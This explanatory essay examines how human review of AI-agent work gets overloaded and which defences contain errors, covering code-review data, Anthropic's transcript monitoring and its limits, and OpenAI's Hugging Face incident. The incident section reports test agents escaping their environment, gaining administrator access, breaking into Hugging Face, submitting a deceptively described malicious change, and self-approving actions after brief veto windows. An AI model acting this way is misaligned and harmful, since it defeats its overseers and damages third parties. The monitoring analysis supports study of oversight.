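A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues normally review before merging it. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's internal records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026.

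The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. This comparison covers up to 564 people because it excludes developers with fewer than three active months. The company's total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5.

Human review thinned as the volume grew. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share with a substantive review, meaning one in which a person wrote a comment, fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Applying these shares to the growth in volume gives the following picture, if they refer to roughly the same months:

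| Type of human review | For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | In April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. The share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

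He and colleagues report that the load per reviewer doubled. They divided all pull requests, including those that no person looked at, by the number of reviewers. Based on the figures in the table, the number of pull requests each reviewer actually handled rose by about 60 per cent. The company kept the increase down by letting more changes through without human review.

The median reviewer consistently wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. Simpler changes are unlikely to explain the increase, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. However, a reviewer can approve without comment after reading carefully and finding nothing wrong.

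In 2025, the time from first commit to merge for the slowest tenth of merged pull requests rose to more than about 66 hours, then fell in early 2026. For pull requests with a substantive human review, the equivalent figure started near 63 hours, peaked near 114 and was still about 73 in 2026. The overall figure fell because fewer pull requests went through substantive human review, so the decline does not show that the delays in review had ended.

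Compared with other changes by the same author in the same month, AI-written changes were about as likely to receive a human review, drew about 9 per cent more comments, and took about 20 per cent longer to go from the first human review to a decision. The thinning of review therefore affected changes across the company, whether or not they carried the company's AI label.

The study can't determine exactly how much of the extra volume AI caused, because developers chose when to adopt the tools. The researchers' main estimate is that AI use at its April 2026 level led to an increase of 1.46 times per developer, with the rest of the growth reflecting company-wide trends. The source of the extra work mattered little to the reviewers. The company had unlimited tool budgets and many new code repositories, so other companies may see slower growth.

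### Do steady merge and revert rates show that review held up?

He and colleagues found no jump in two common signs of trouble. They call the merge rate, the share of pull requests that the company accepted, "essentially flat". The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly.

The merge rate fell from 91 to 85 per cent, so the share of pull requests that were not merged rose by two thirds. Reviewers may have become stricter, or developers may have abandoned more drafts because AI made them easy to produce. The merge rate does not show whether reviewers' decisions were right, since a reviewer who approved everything unread would produce a rate of 100 per cent.

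Reverts are better evidence because they come after the review, but a large decline in review can leave their rate almost unchanged. Suppose 5 per cent of changes contain a defect and a substantive human review catches half of these defects, while silent approvals and automated checks catch none. If the share of changes that get a substantive review falls from 39 to 21 per cent, the share that reach users with a defect rises only from 4.0 to 4.5 per cent. Developers would notice and undo only some of those defects, so the rise could easily be hidden by other variation in the revert rate.

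With 3.1 times as many pull requests, about 3.4 times as many defective changes would reach users in this example. The people who repair the damage would therefore have much more work, even though the defect rate would be roughly stable.

The data on bug fixes are also ambiguous. At the level of AI use in April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown by an estimated 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The fixes may have repaired a mix of new defects and old ones that developers finally had time for. AI tools also title pull requests more consistently than people do, which makes their fixes easier to count.

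To look for new defects, He and colleagues checked whether a developer who made an AI-written change opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week. This happened 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes. But these developers also added new features 4.8 points more often, so they appear to have been busier overall. The difference between the two effects was close to zero, and a two-week window gave similar results. The check doesn't count defects that someone else fixed or that surfaced a month later.

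A more favourable possibility is that the AI reviewers caught enough defects to make up for the missing human comments. The company's records don't show whether they did, because nobody planted defects to compare what human and AI reviewers would catch.

He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, and their evidence supports that. But a moderate decline would probably have produced the same evidence, so it doesn't show that review held up. By the end, AI had written about 90 per cent of pull requests and reviewed most of them, so the company had in effect built a pipeline in which one AI system checks another. It is unknown whether errors passed through because the two systems shared blind spots.

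### Unreviewed changes outside one company

Open-source projects show a similar pattern, but low review rates there don't always result from overload. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80 per cent of pull requests without signs of AI use had a formal review by someone other than the author, and this share stayed steady. The median gap in review rates between these and pull requests with signs of AI use was 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors produced much of it.

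Review was rarest for contributors whom the study calls fleet operators, a name that suggests people running many agents. Humans reviewed fewer than 30 per cent of their pull requests, down from about 50 per cent in early 2024, when the study's methods detected no AI-written pull requests. Some 30 points of the 50-point gap between fleet operators and the usual review rate of 80 per cent therefore existed before the agents arrived, though agents may have widened it.

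*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review. Contributors with little or no ownership of the code, whose work one would expect maintainers to check most carefully, got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members. The pull requests written with AI closed sooner than others, whereas AI-written changes at He and colleagues' company took longer. The company comparison held the author, month and size of the change constant, while the open-source averages may partly reflect smaller or less important changes.

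A missing review is therefore weak evidence of overload unless the number of reviewers and their workload are also known. He and colleagues had both figures, so their case is more convincing than the larger collections of public code.

### Fifty transcripts a week

AI laboratories use agents heavily in their own research. At Anthropic, human code review has already become a bottleneck, according to The Decoder. Separately, staff there review transcripts, the records of what an agent did in a session, to find agents that have behaved dangerously or gone beyond their instructions.

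*Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report by Soni, cites Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents working on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Software screens every action before an agent carries it out, so most of the checking happens without a person. The software made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total.

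Other software examines transcripts afterwards and flags suspicious ones. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly 100,000 flags a week and about 50 transcripts reviewed by people. It takes the first figure from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and the second from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The researchers work for Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and they argue for more disclosure to governments. The security blog rud.is (2026) also gives the figure of 50 in its summary of the risk report and explains that a second filter removes false alarms before researchers see the rest.

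Pistillo and colleagues also estimate the total number of transcripts. If 100,000 flags represent one or two transcripts in every thousand, the agents produce between 50 and 100 million a week. The 50 human reviews then give very different percentages depending on the comparison:

| Measure | Share | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: flagged transcripts that people review | 0.05% | 1 in 2,000 |
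| Anthropic: all transcripts that people review | 0.00005–0.0001% | 1 in 1–2 million |
| OpenAI: internal coding-agent runs escalated for review | 0.001–0.01% | 1 in 10,000–100,000 |

The first share shows how much the filter narrows down the flags, and the second shows how little of the agents' total activity a person sees. Pistillo and colleagues infer the OpenAI figure from that company's reporting. It counts runs escalated for review and covers only coding agents, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's staff read more than Anthropic's.

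Even the 0.05 per cent may be based on reviews and flags that cover different activity. The number of reviews comes from an August report and the number of flags from a September one. Between the two reports, Anthropic extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its leading agents, as described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. This may have raised the number of flags, in which case the 50 reviews came from a smaller pool of flags than the September number.

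### Does reading so few flags mean that reviewers are overloaded?

The figure of fifty reviews a week measures how many cases are selected for human review. To show overload, we would need to know how many cases sent to reviewers waited too long or got too little attention. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as reporting that reviews "almost always happen within a week" of the transcript's creation, which suggests that no large backlog had formed. However, the queue may be short only because the filter sends reviewers no more than they can read.

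Most of the other 99,950 flags are presumably false alarms, but the danger is that the filter also discards real problems, and the figures don't show how many. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic did not test its AI summaries and human reviews extensively.

Reviewing a random sample of the discarded flags would help, but 50 would not be enough. When a random sample of *n* cases contains no problems, the true share of problems could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. If reviewers read 50 discarded flags and found nothing wrong, up to 6 per cent of the rest could still be real problems, or about 6,000 a week. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent would take 3,000 reviews, or 60 weeks of work at the present rate.

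Pistillo and colleagues worry most about a sudden surge. They imagine an incident that creates 5,000 flags needing human review. At 50 a week, clearing them would take 100 weeks, even if no other cases arrived. They accept that a company could review flags faster in an emergency. Many of the flags would probably share a cause, so reviewers might understand the incident after reading a few, as the insurer's approver could with 27 escalations from one database failure.

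In an actual incident at OpenAI, most of the delay came after human review had begun. The company's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that, so a shorter review queue would hardly have helped. A single incident in which review began quickly can't show what would happen if hundreds of flags arrived together.

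According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the company flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 per cent of those it scanned, for closer examination. Reading them at 50 a week would take more than 3,500 years, so Anthropic used its own models to work out what had happened. It did not find one January incident until August.

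## When an overloaded human check is the most dangerous point

An overloaded human reviewer is the most dangerous point in a pipeline if fixing the review stage would prevent more harm than a comparable fix elsewhere, such as to agents that make mistakes, software that multiplies requests or services that run out of capacity. This depends mostly on what happens to work that nobody has reviewed properly.

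The argument for the claim has five steps:

1. Errors and request bursts can start anywhere in the pipeline, but both end up with the same person.
2. The insurer can't enlarge that stage quickly.
3. An overloaded server returns errors and sets off alarms. An overloaded approver can go on approving letters, so nothing appears to have failed.
4. Other people rely on the approval. Managers may let the agents prepare larger payments, or drop a check of their own, because a person looks at every case before it leaves.
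5. Nobody sees the case after the approver does. Once the insurer has paid the wrong person, it may never recover the money.

This is the danger in the oversight saturation that Reid and colleagues describe: the harm can grow even if no agent gets any worse.

### Four times the load, twelve times the harm

Suppose again that each agent errs in 5 per cent of cases and that no agent repairs another's mistakes, so 18.5 per cent of letters are faulty. The number of faulty letters that leave the company each hour is then

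*λ* × 0.185 × *m*

where *λ* is the number of cases an hour and *m* is the share of faulty letters that the approver misses. A burst raises *λ*, and if the approver hurries to keep up, it raises *m* as well. At 36 cases an hour, each case gets 100 seconds. The detection rates in the table are assumptions.

| | Normal load | Overload |
|---|---|---|
| Cases an hour | 9 | 36 |
| Faulty letters an hour | 1.7 | 6.7 |
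| Share of faulty letters caught (assumed) | 80% | 40% |
| Faulty letters caught an hour | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Faulty letters sent an hour | 0.33 | 4.0 |
| Share of all letters approved | 85% | 93% |

The load grows fourfold and the miss rate triples, from 20 to 60 per cent, so twelve times as many faulty letters go out. Over an eight-hour day, that is 32 instead of about three. The size of the increase depends on how far detection falls. It would be fourfold if the approver still caught 80 per cent of the faults, and twentyfold if the approver caught none.

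The harm also depends on whether the extra cases are duplicates. The table assumes 36 different claims. If a fault instead sends nine claims through four times each, only 1.7 claims an hour are faulty, but the approver has four chances to wrongly approve each one. An approver who judged each copy independently would reject all four copies of a faulty claim only 2.6 per cent of the time (0.4⁴), so about 1.6 claims an hour would produce at least one wrong letter. If the approver made the same judgement about all four copies, 1.0 claims an hour would do so. Duplicates therefore multiply the number of customers harmed by between three and five.

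With 36 different claims an hour, restoring the approver's detection rate to 80 per cent would cut the faulty letters sent from 4.0 to 1.3 an hour, while halving the error rate of all four agents would cut them only to 2.1. On these figures, the approver is the most dangerous point. To restore the 80 per cent rate, the insurer has to send the approver fewer cases, because asking the approver to concentrate won't work. Most of the repair work therefore takes place earlier in the pipeline.

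### A failure that looks like good work

During this overload, the usual figures would look good to a manager even though the approver is missing faults. The approver finishes four times as many cases, the queue is short, and twice as many faults are caught. The approval rate has risen from 85 to 93 per cent, which could suggest that the agents have improved. The insurer learns of the missed faults only if customers complain or someone rechecks the approved letters.

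The damage can outlast the overload if developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train the next version of the system on them. A tired reviewer may quickly approve a fluent, confident summary, so the training would favour output that is easy to approve. Mitchell and colleagues describe this feedback loop as a risk but haven't measured it. If the insurer used approved letters as examples for its agents, 4.3 per cent of the examples would be faulty at normal load and 12 per cent during the overload.

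### If unreviewed work has to wait

An approver who refuses to hurry examines 12 of the 36 cases each hour, so the insurer needs a rule for the other 24. Default-allow lets them go ahead and default-deny blocks them. Besanson warns that default-allow makes escalation to a person "a no-op under load", meaning a step that does nothing. The next table assumes that the approver catches 80 per cent of faults in a five-minute review and never rejects a sound letter.

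| What happens at 36 cases an hour | Faulty letters sent an hour | Sound letters held back an hour |
|---|---|---|
| The approver hurries through all 36 | 4.0 | 0 |
| The approver examines 12 and the rest go ahead | 4.9 | 0 |
| The approver examines 12 and the rest wait | 0.4 | 20 |

With default-deny, overload mainly causes delay. After one eight-hour day, 192 cases are waiting, which is two more days' work even if no new ones arrive. A family whose house has flooded may need money for a hotel that night, and its claim could be anywhere in the queue. Customers ring to ask where their money is, so managers at least learn that the approver can't keep up.

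However, a default-deny rule only stops actions that nobody has reviewed, and the software counts a case as reviewed even if the approver clicks "approve" after five seconds. Pressure on the approver to do this grows as customers get angrier about the delay. The system can then revert to the behavior in the first row of the table without anyone changing a setting.

Delay is also dangerous when the item in the queue is a warning. For example, while a vulnerability report waits for the Linux kernel's overloaded maintainers, attackers can exploit the flaw. If a warning concerns an organisation's own agents, the safer default is to stop the agents until someone has investigated.

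### The break-in at Hugging Face

Some systems have no human checkpoint to overload. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can attack a program through a given weakness. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) explains that the agents had no direct internet access but reached the internet through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI risks, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised board inside Artifactory. About 700 of them joined the attack.

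Neither OpenAI nor METR describes a step at which a person had to approve an agent's action, and OpenAI's test setup makes one unlikely. OpenAI offers customers a mode called auto-review, in which a second model examines actions that need elevated permissions and either blocks the risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. The test runs did not use this mode. The attack therefore apparently did not involve an overloaded approver.

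The agents developed their own default-allow approval rule with a very short time limit. METR reports that one agent posted a high-stakes proposal on the board, waited about 40 seconds for vetoes, and went ahead when none came.

People at OpenAI made decisions about whole test runs instead of single actions:

- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the internal network. Responders found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
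- Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it unavailable. Responders investigated the next day, discovered that agents had gained administrator access, and took the system offline.
- On 7 July, OpenAI approved the restart of its experiments on a rebuilt Artifactory.
- From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July.
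- On 19 July, another alarm led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it found evidence linking its agents to the break-in.

Agents had held administrator access since 26 June, but responders discovered this silent failure only after a visible one, an outage caused by the request load. OpenAI took more than a week to notice the break-in, which caused no outage there. The compromise might have gone unnoticed for longer in a system that coped better with the load.

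The incident is weaker evidence about overloaded people. On 27 June the responders had received an alarm and knew about the message board, but the run continued. Neither account attributes this to their workload, and METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the events before the break-in as warning signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

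Most of the danger arose earlier, in the design of the tests. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. According to METR, impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The agents also had access to a shared Artifactory, where they could find one another's messages. Removing the impossible tasks or separating the agents' access would probably have reduced the danger more than adding an approver. The agents exchanged 70,000 messages and files in five days, and a person who spent one minute on each would have needed about 29 working weeks to review them.

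OpenAI's safety, security and research staff are now supposed to pause an activity if they receive an urgent alert about it and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, and that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested. OpenAI ran these tests itself, with hindsight, and METR did not assess the safeguards. Staff might also have let the run continue after an earlier alert, as they did on 27 June, so the 30-minute rule may matter as much as the better monitoring.

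### Is a weak check better than none?

In the claims example, the hurried approver still stops 2.7 of the 6.7 faulty letters that would otherwise go out each hour. A weak check therefore does some good as long as everything else stays the same.

But having an approver can lead others to remove their own checks. Suppose the insurer had a program that compared every letter with the claim form and caught half of the faulty ones, but switched it off because the approver caught 80 per cent. At 9 cases an hour, the approver alone lets through 0.33 faulty letters an hour, while the program alone would let through 0.83. At 36 cases an hour, the approver lets through 4.0 and the program would let through 3.3, so the insurer would be better off with only the program. Keeping both would let through 2.0 if their misses were independent.

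Relying on a human approver does harm once the approver catches fewer errors than the checks that others dropped would have caught. An organisation that chose to rely on the approver at normal load may not notice when this happens, because no alarm goes off when the approver's detection rate falls.

The same kind of reliance contributed to the Hugging Face incident, although the trusted barrier there was technical. OpenAI ran the tests without some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it relied on the isolated environment to contain them. When agents found a way out of that environment, the safeguards that might have stopped them were off.

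### Should people leave the loop?

If an overloaded approver catches so little, an organisation could conclude that people are a bottleneck and remove them. Software can check every action at any hour, and its capacity can grow with the number of agents. Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands supports this view for permission prompts, because even a mediocre automatic check could do better than its testers did. A stronger version of the argument is that alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, will eventually make human oversight unnecessary.

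Mitchell and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. They agree that current approval schemes work badly, but they blame systems that require attention without supporting it. They think people matter most in rare events and in situations that require deep familiarity with the work. They respond that the argument from alignment depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. They also point out that training on people's preferences is an unreliable substitute for oversight, because people tend to prefer fluent and agreeable answers even when those answers make them less critical.

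They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a plan already under way. This difference is real, but it does not show that people can't adapt. Their argument is strongest against schemes that require one person to approve a long series of actions, and weaker against schemes that require a few well-prepared decisions.

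METR's investigation shows some of the difficulties of handing review to software. The researchers had six days to analyze about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. At a million tokens each and an ordinary reading speed, one person would need more than 30 working years to read them all. The team therefore delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR says the investigation would otherwise have been impossible in the time available, but it also describes serious mistakes by the agents. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

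An agent in the attack used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, under a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers had a second analysis agent review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the attacking agent had received approval on the message board. That approval had come from the other agents taking part in the attack. METR warns that its analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing.

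These researchers were also overloaded, but they said so and explained which conclusions were less certain as a result. An approver who can only choose "approve" or "reject" cannot do this. A third button for cases the approver has not had time to check would make some of the overload visible.

Neither side's argument covers every kind of decision. For a single command, an automatic check that catches more than a tired person is an improvement, provided it doesn't miss the same problems as the agent. But a person still has to decide what to do after the software raises an alarm. At OpenAI, people decided to continue on 27 June and to restart on 7 July. Automating routine approvals would give people more time for decisions like these.

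### When the claim holds

An overloaded human check is likely to be the most dangerous point of a system if all of these conditions are met:

- Bursts reach the reviewer at full strength, together with the agents' errors.
- The reviewer can let work through without examining it, whatever the written rule says.
- Nobody measures how many faults the reviewer misses.
- No other check is likely to catch those faults before they do lasting harm.

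If work actually stops until someone reviews it, the main danger is delay. If agents act without a checkpoint, as at OpenAI, the danger comes from their permissions, tasks and the response to alarms. Reversible actions need less protection. Besanson's framework drops its special constraints for actions that anyone can undo at no cost, provided that no outside obligation applies and mistakes in either direction are equally bad.

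Few of the insurer's decisions are that harmless. A payment to a fraudster meets the last condition because the money is usually gone by the time anyone checks. A wrongful refusal is easier to undo if the customer complains, because the insurer can still pay late. But the customer with the burst pipe may not complain, because she received a polite letter citing a real clause of her policy and may believe it.

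## Containing errors and requests before they reach people

The best place to catch a wrong date is between agents, before later agents use it. A burst of requests is easier to stop at the database than in the approver's queue.

### Fixed fields instead of free text

In a structured handoff, an agent fills in a schema, a fixed list of fields, instead of sending free text to the next agent. Ordinary software can check the fields and refuse the handoff if one is empty or holds the wrong kind of value. For a claims pipeline, Reid and colleagues suggest fields for the claim number, policy number, date of the incident, amount and supporting documents.

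In one example of how a schema helps, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. Without a schema, the chatbot sends the booking agent an accurate summary that doesn't mention the departure airport. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. With a schema, the fields for airport and cabin class are visibly empty, so the booking agent stops and asks the chatbot to find out.

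This works only if the chatbot leaves unknown fields empty. A model may instead fill a required field with a plausible guess, which the next agent can't distinguish from a fact. A schema should therefore accept "unknown" as a value.

A schema also can't catch a well-formed wrong value. 5 March is a valid date, so the burst-pipe claim would pass the check. The insurer could add a second field for the date exactly as the customer wrote it, "03/05", and have a program flag every date with two readings. But 132 days of the year are ambiguous this way, so if all customers wrote dates in numbers, the program would flag about three of the nine claims an hour. An online form with a calendar would avoid the problem. This fits another recommendation from Reid and colleagues, to ask first whether a step needs an agent.

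### Asking a question before an error spreads

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) built AgentAsk, a small language model that reads each message between agents and can ask a question before the work continues. To see what the questions should cover, they examined 824 logs of multi-agent runs and sorted the handoff errors into four types. The last column of the table comes from their later tests of AgentAsk.

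| Type of handoff error | Share of errors in the logs | Settled by one question |
|---|---|---|
| Signal corruption: a wrong fact, unit or structure | 36.8% | 75.4% |
| Data gap: a missing detail | 29.1% | 82.5% |
| Referential drift: agents use one name for different things | 27.3% | 58.3% |
| Capability gap: an agent gets work it is unsuited to | 6.8% | 49.5% |

Required fields mainly help with data gaps. The wrong date is a case of signal corruption, the largest group. A schema catches this kind of error only when the value is malformed.

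AgentAsk decides whether to ask, which agent to ask and what to ask. Lin and colleagues first trained it to imitate a larger model's decisions, then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score. AgentAsk gained a point for a question that left nothing more to clarify and lost a point for one that needed a follow-up. It also lost points for asking frequently and gained more for a correct final answer.

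Across four agent frameworks and five benchmarks, AgentAsk raised average accuracy by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points, which removed about a sixth of the wrong answers. A similar reduction in the insurer's pipeline would cut faulty letters from 13 to 11 a day, if the agents repaired nothing themselves. In one test on mathematics questions, AgentAsk made runs 8 per cent slower and 5 per cent more expensive. GPT-5 in the same role was 0.24 points more accurate, but made runs 29 per cent slower and 34 per cent more expensive.

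Asking too many questions can undo the benefit. On a programming benchmark, AgentAsk raised the agents' score from 79.0 to 83.6 per cent and made runs 3 per cent slower. A version that Lin and colleagues trained only on the final answer scored 79.7 per cent and made runs 23 per cent slower.

The figures for settled errors deserve some caution because Lin and colleagues count an error as settled if AgentAsk doesn't call for another question. That doesn't prove the answer was right. AgentAsk would also probably not question a date as ordinary as 5 March.

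### Labelling each claim in a message

Xie and colleagues designed a more thorough defence, a layer of software that checks every message between agents. It works in four steps:

1. The layer splits the message into separate claims, such as "the loss occurred on 5 March".
2. It compares each claim with those it has already confirmed. A claim that follows from them is green, one that contradicts them is red, and any other is yellow.
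3. Depending on the setting, it either verifies a yellow claim or passes it on with a note that it is uncertain. To verify a claim, the layer searches for outside evidence and has a language model judge it.
4. If a message contains a red claim, the layer returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a rewrite. After a fixed number of failed rewrites, it removes the red claims and passes on any remaining yellow ones with a warning.

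The layer has three settings for verifying yellow claims. Speed verifies none, Balanced verifies those from influential agents such as hubs, and Strict verifies them all. The date 5 March would be yellow because nothing confirmed supports or contradicts it. Under Speed, the date would pass to the triage agent unchecked. The same would probably happen under Balanced, since the intake agent is not a hub. Strict would catch the mistake only if the verifier could open the claim form and recognised that the date was ambiguous.

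Xie and colleagues tested the layer in MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph by planting one false claim in each run, either stated plainly or disguised as company policy or a security warning. For comparison, they tested agents that checked their own messages, a guardrail called AGrail that screens whole messages, and a program that controls which agent may act next.

| Defence | Final result not infected | Task finished without infection |
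|---|---|---|
| Agents check their own messages | 32% | 32% |
| Control over which agent acts next | 76% | 16% |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% |
| Claim layer, Speed | 89% | 88% |
| Claim layer, Balanced | 93% | 91% |
| Claim layer, Strict | 94% | 93% |

The headline claim that the layer prevents final infection in at least 89 per cent of runs describes the average for its weakest setting. Individual results were sometimes much worse. In LangGraph, Speed stopped 58 per cent of the claims disguised as company policy, but only 20 per cent of those in data-analysis tasks.

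The averages also include the plainly stated claims, which rarely spread even without a defence. For the disguised claims alone, Speed prevented infection in 86 per cent of runs and Strict in 93 per cent, compared with 6 per cent when agents checked their own messages. These results are for deliberate attacks. An accidental error may be easier to stop because nobody has disguised it, or harder because no evidence contradicts it.

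More verification did not always help. When LangGraph agents answered general-knowledge questions and the false claim was presented as a security warning, Strict prevented infection in 45 per cent of runs, compared with 82.5 per cent for Speed. This may be because the verifier sometimes confirmed the false claim, and later agents then trusted it.

Blocking false claims was essential. When Xie and colleagues had the layer detect them without blocking them, only 3.1 per cent of runs escaped infection, barely more than the 2.2 per cent with no defence. A warning that leaves the message unchanged may therefore do little for the insurer either.

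### False blocks and extra load

A defence can also prevent infection by stopping agents from finishing the task. AGrail kept 79 per cent of results free of the false claim, but only 11 per cent of runs finished the task without infection. It replaces any message it flags as unsafe with a placeholder, which may leave the next agent with nothing to work on. The claim layer removes or returns individual claims instead, and its two figures differ by less than two percentage points.

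Xie and colleagues don't report how often their layer blocks a sound claim. In a separate test, the default program for assigning the first labels mislabelled 29 per cent of claims. It labelled only 2.3 per cent of the unsupported claims green, so its mistakes rarely gave a false claim immediate approval. Its other mistakes could have led to unnecessary checks or rewrites of sound claims.

All this checking uses computing capacity. Without a defence, a task in one of the tests took about 7,400 tokens and 41 seconds. With the layer, the averages were 20,800 tokens and 150 seconds for Speed, and 56,300 tokens and 215 seconds for Strict. If a server's load grows in proportion to tokens, Speed would raise it from 40 per cent of capacity to 113 per cent. An insurer that added the layer without adding capacity could cause the overload it wanted to avoid. AgentAsk's 5 per cent overhead would raise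 the same server's load only to 42 per cent.

One way to limit this overhead is to thoroughly check only a few important factual claims. For the insurer, these would include the date of loss, the amount and the bank account. Xie and colleagues also suggest running their software on saved logs when an immediate check would be too slow. This can help investigators trace an error, but it can't stop the first wrong letter from being sent.

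### Comparing the letter with the original form

Reid and colleagues recommend checking the final result against the original request, as well as checking each agent's work. At the insurer, a checking agent could record the date, damage and amount from the claim form before it sees the letter, then compare them with the letter. This would catch any mistake that made the two differ, whichever agent made it.

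The checking agent could still read 03/05 as 5 March. Using a different company's model makes a shared mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out. A simple program that lists both possible dates is a better check on a language model here, because it doesn't rely on the model's interpretation of the form.

Once a check finds an error, the pipeline has to correct it. Simply asking the agent to try again can work badly, because the failed attempt stays in its context and may mislead it. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) gives a formula for the chance of success within *K* attempts:

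*p*₀ + (1 − *p*₀)[1 − (1 − *p*₁)^(*K* − 1)]

Here *p*₀ is the chance of success on the first attempt and *p*₁ the chance when a failed attempt is still in the context. If these are 60 and 30 per cent, at least one of three attempts succeeds 80 per cent of the time. If the attempts were independent and each started afresh, the figure would be 94 per cent.

Rollback provides such a fresh start. The pipeline saves its state at certain points, and after an error it returns to a state saved before the error and repeats the work from there. If the insurer restores the state saved just after the intake agent finished, the wrong date comes back too. A log of each handoff helps to find the right point. The intake agent may misread the date the same way again, so the second attempt also needs the information that 03/05 can be read two ways.

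Rollback can't recall a letter or payment that has already been sent. Reid and colleagues suggest pairing saved states with a cancellation window. The insurer could, for example, hold approved payments for an hour before releasing them.

### Spacing and limiting retries

Backoff with jitter is the usual name for the growing, partly random delays that Pandey and Singh recommend against retry storms. The scheduler in *HiveMind* (2026) waits

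min(*d*_max, *d*_base × 2^*k* + a random time between 0 and *d*_base)

before retry *k*. The wait doubles each time until it reaches the maximum, *d*_max. The random part stays small, though. With a base of one second and *k* = 3, the wait is between 8 and 9 seconds, so 100 agents that began waiting together would all return within one second. A random wait between 0 and 8 seconds would spread them out to about 12 a second.

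Developers often leave out these precautions. Mehan and Saluja (2026), in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, searched 200 open-source Python projects and found 113 retry settings in 23 of them. Only one included a random delay, and 31 per cent used no delay. The projects were ordinary networked services, so the figures may differ for agent software.

Retries may do harm even when they are well spaced. Mehan and Saluja simulated a chain of five services, each running at half its capacity, and made three of them fail 60 per cent of requests. Without retries, 55.4 per cent of requests succeeded. With up to three retries, spaced by growing and random delays, only 41.5 per cent succeeded, because the retries took places in the queue from new requests. A 34 per cent rise in load was enough to cause this drop. Their formula had predicted a tenfold rise, but full queues turned many requests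 away.

A 10 per cent retry budget, like the one Zhang and Wang tested, lets each layer of software send at most 1.1 requests for every request it receives. With four layers, the multiplication is at most

1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46

compared with 81 when each layer tries three times. If the policy database failed, the insurer's nine claims an hour would produce about 13 queries instead of 729.

However, this budget works poorly at nine claims an hour. Ten per cent of nine is less than one, so a single dropped connection could use up the hour's retries and leave none for the next claim. A simpler rule for a small pipeline is to let only one of the four layers retry. With three tries per claim, the database would then receive at most 27 queries an hour.

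Budgets can also adapt to the state of the system. In Mehan and Saluja's design, the budget starts at 20 per cent and halves every second while more than 30 per cent of requests fail or the service signals that it is overloaded. Such a signal is a form of backpressure, which makes earlier stages slow down or stop. With this budget, the success rate in the simulation was 54.9 per cent, almost the same as without retries. The budget prevented nearly all the harm from retries, but retrying did not improve on giving up after the first attempt in any of the three simulated failures.

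### Circuit breakers and duplicate detection

A circuit breaker stops calls to a component that keeps failing. In normal use the breaker is closed and lets requests through. It opens after repeated errors and rejects requests immediately. After a waiting period, it lets a test request through and closes again if that request succeeds.

A breaker on the insurer's policy database would also protect the approver if the triage agent held its claims while the breaker was open. The software would send one alert to a technician who can repair the database, and the approver would not receive 27 escalations an hour.

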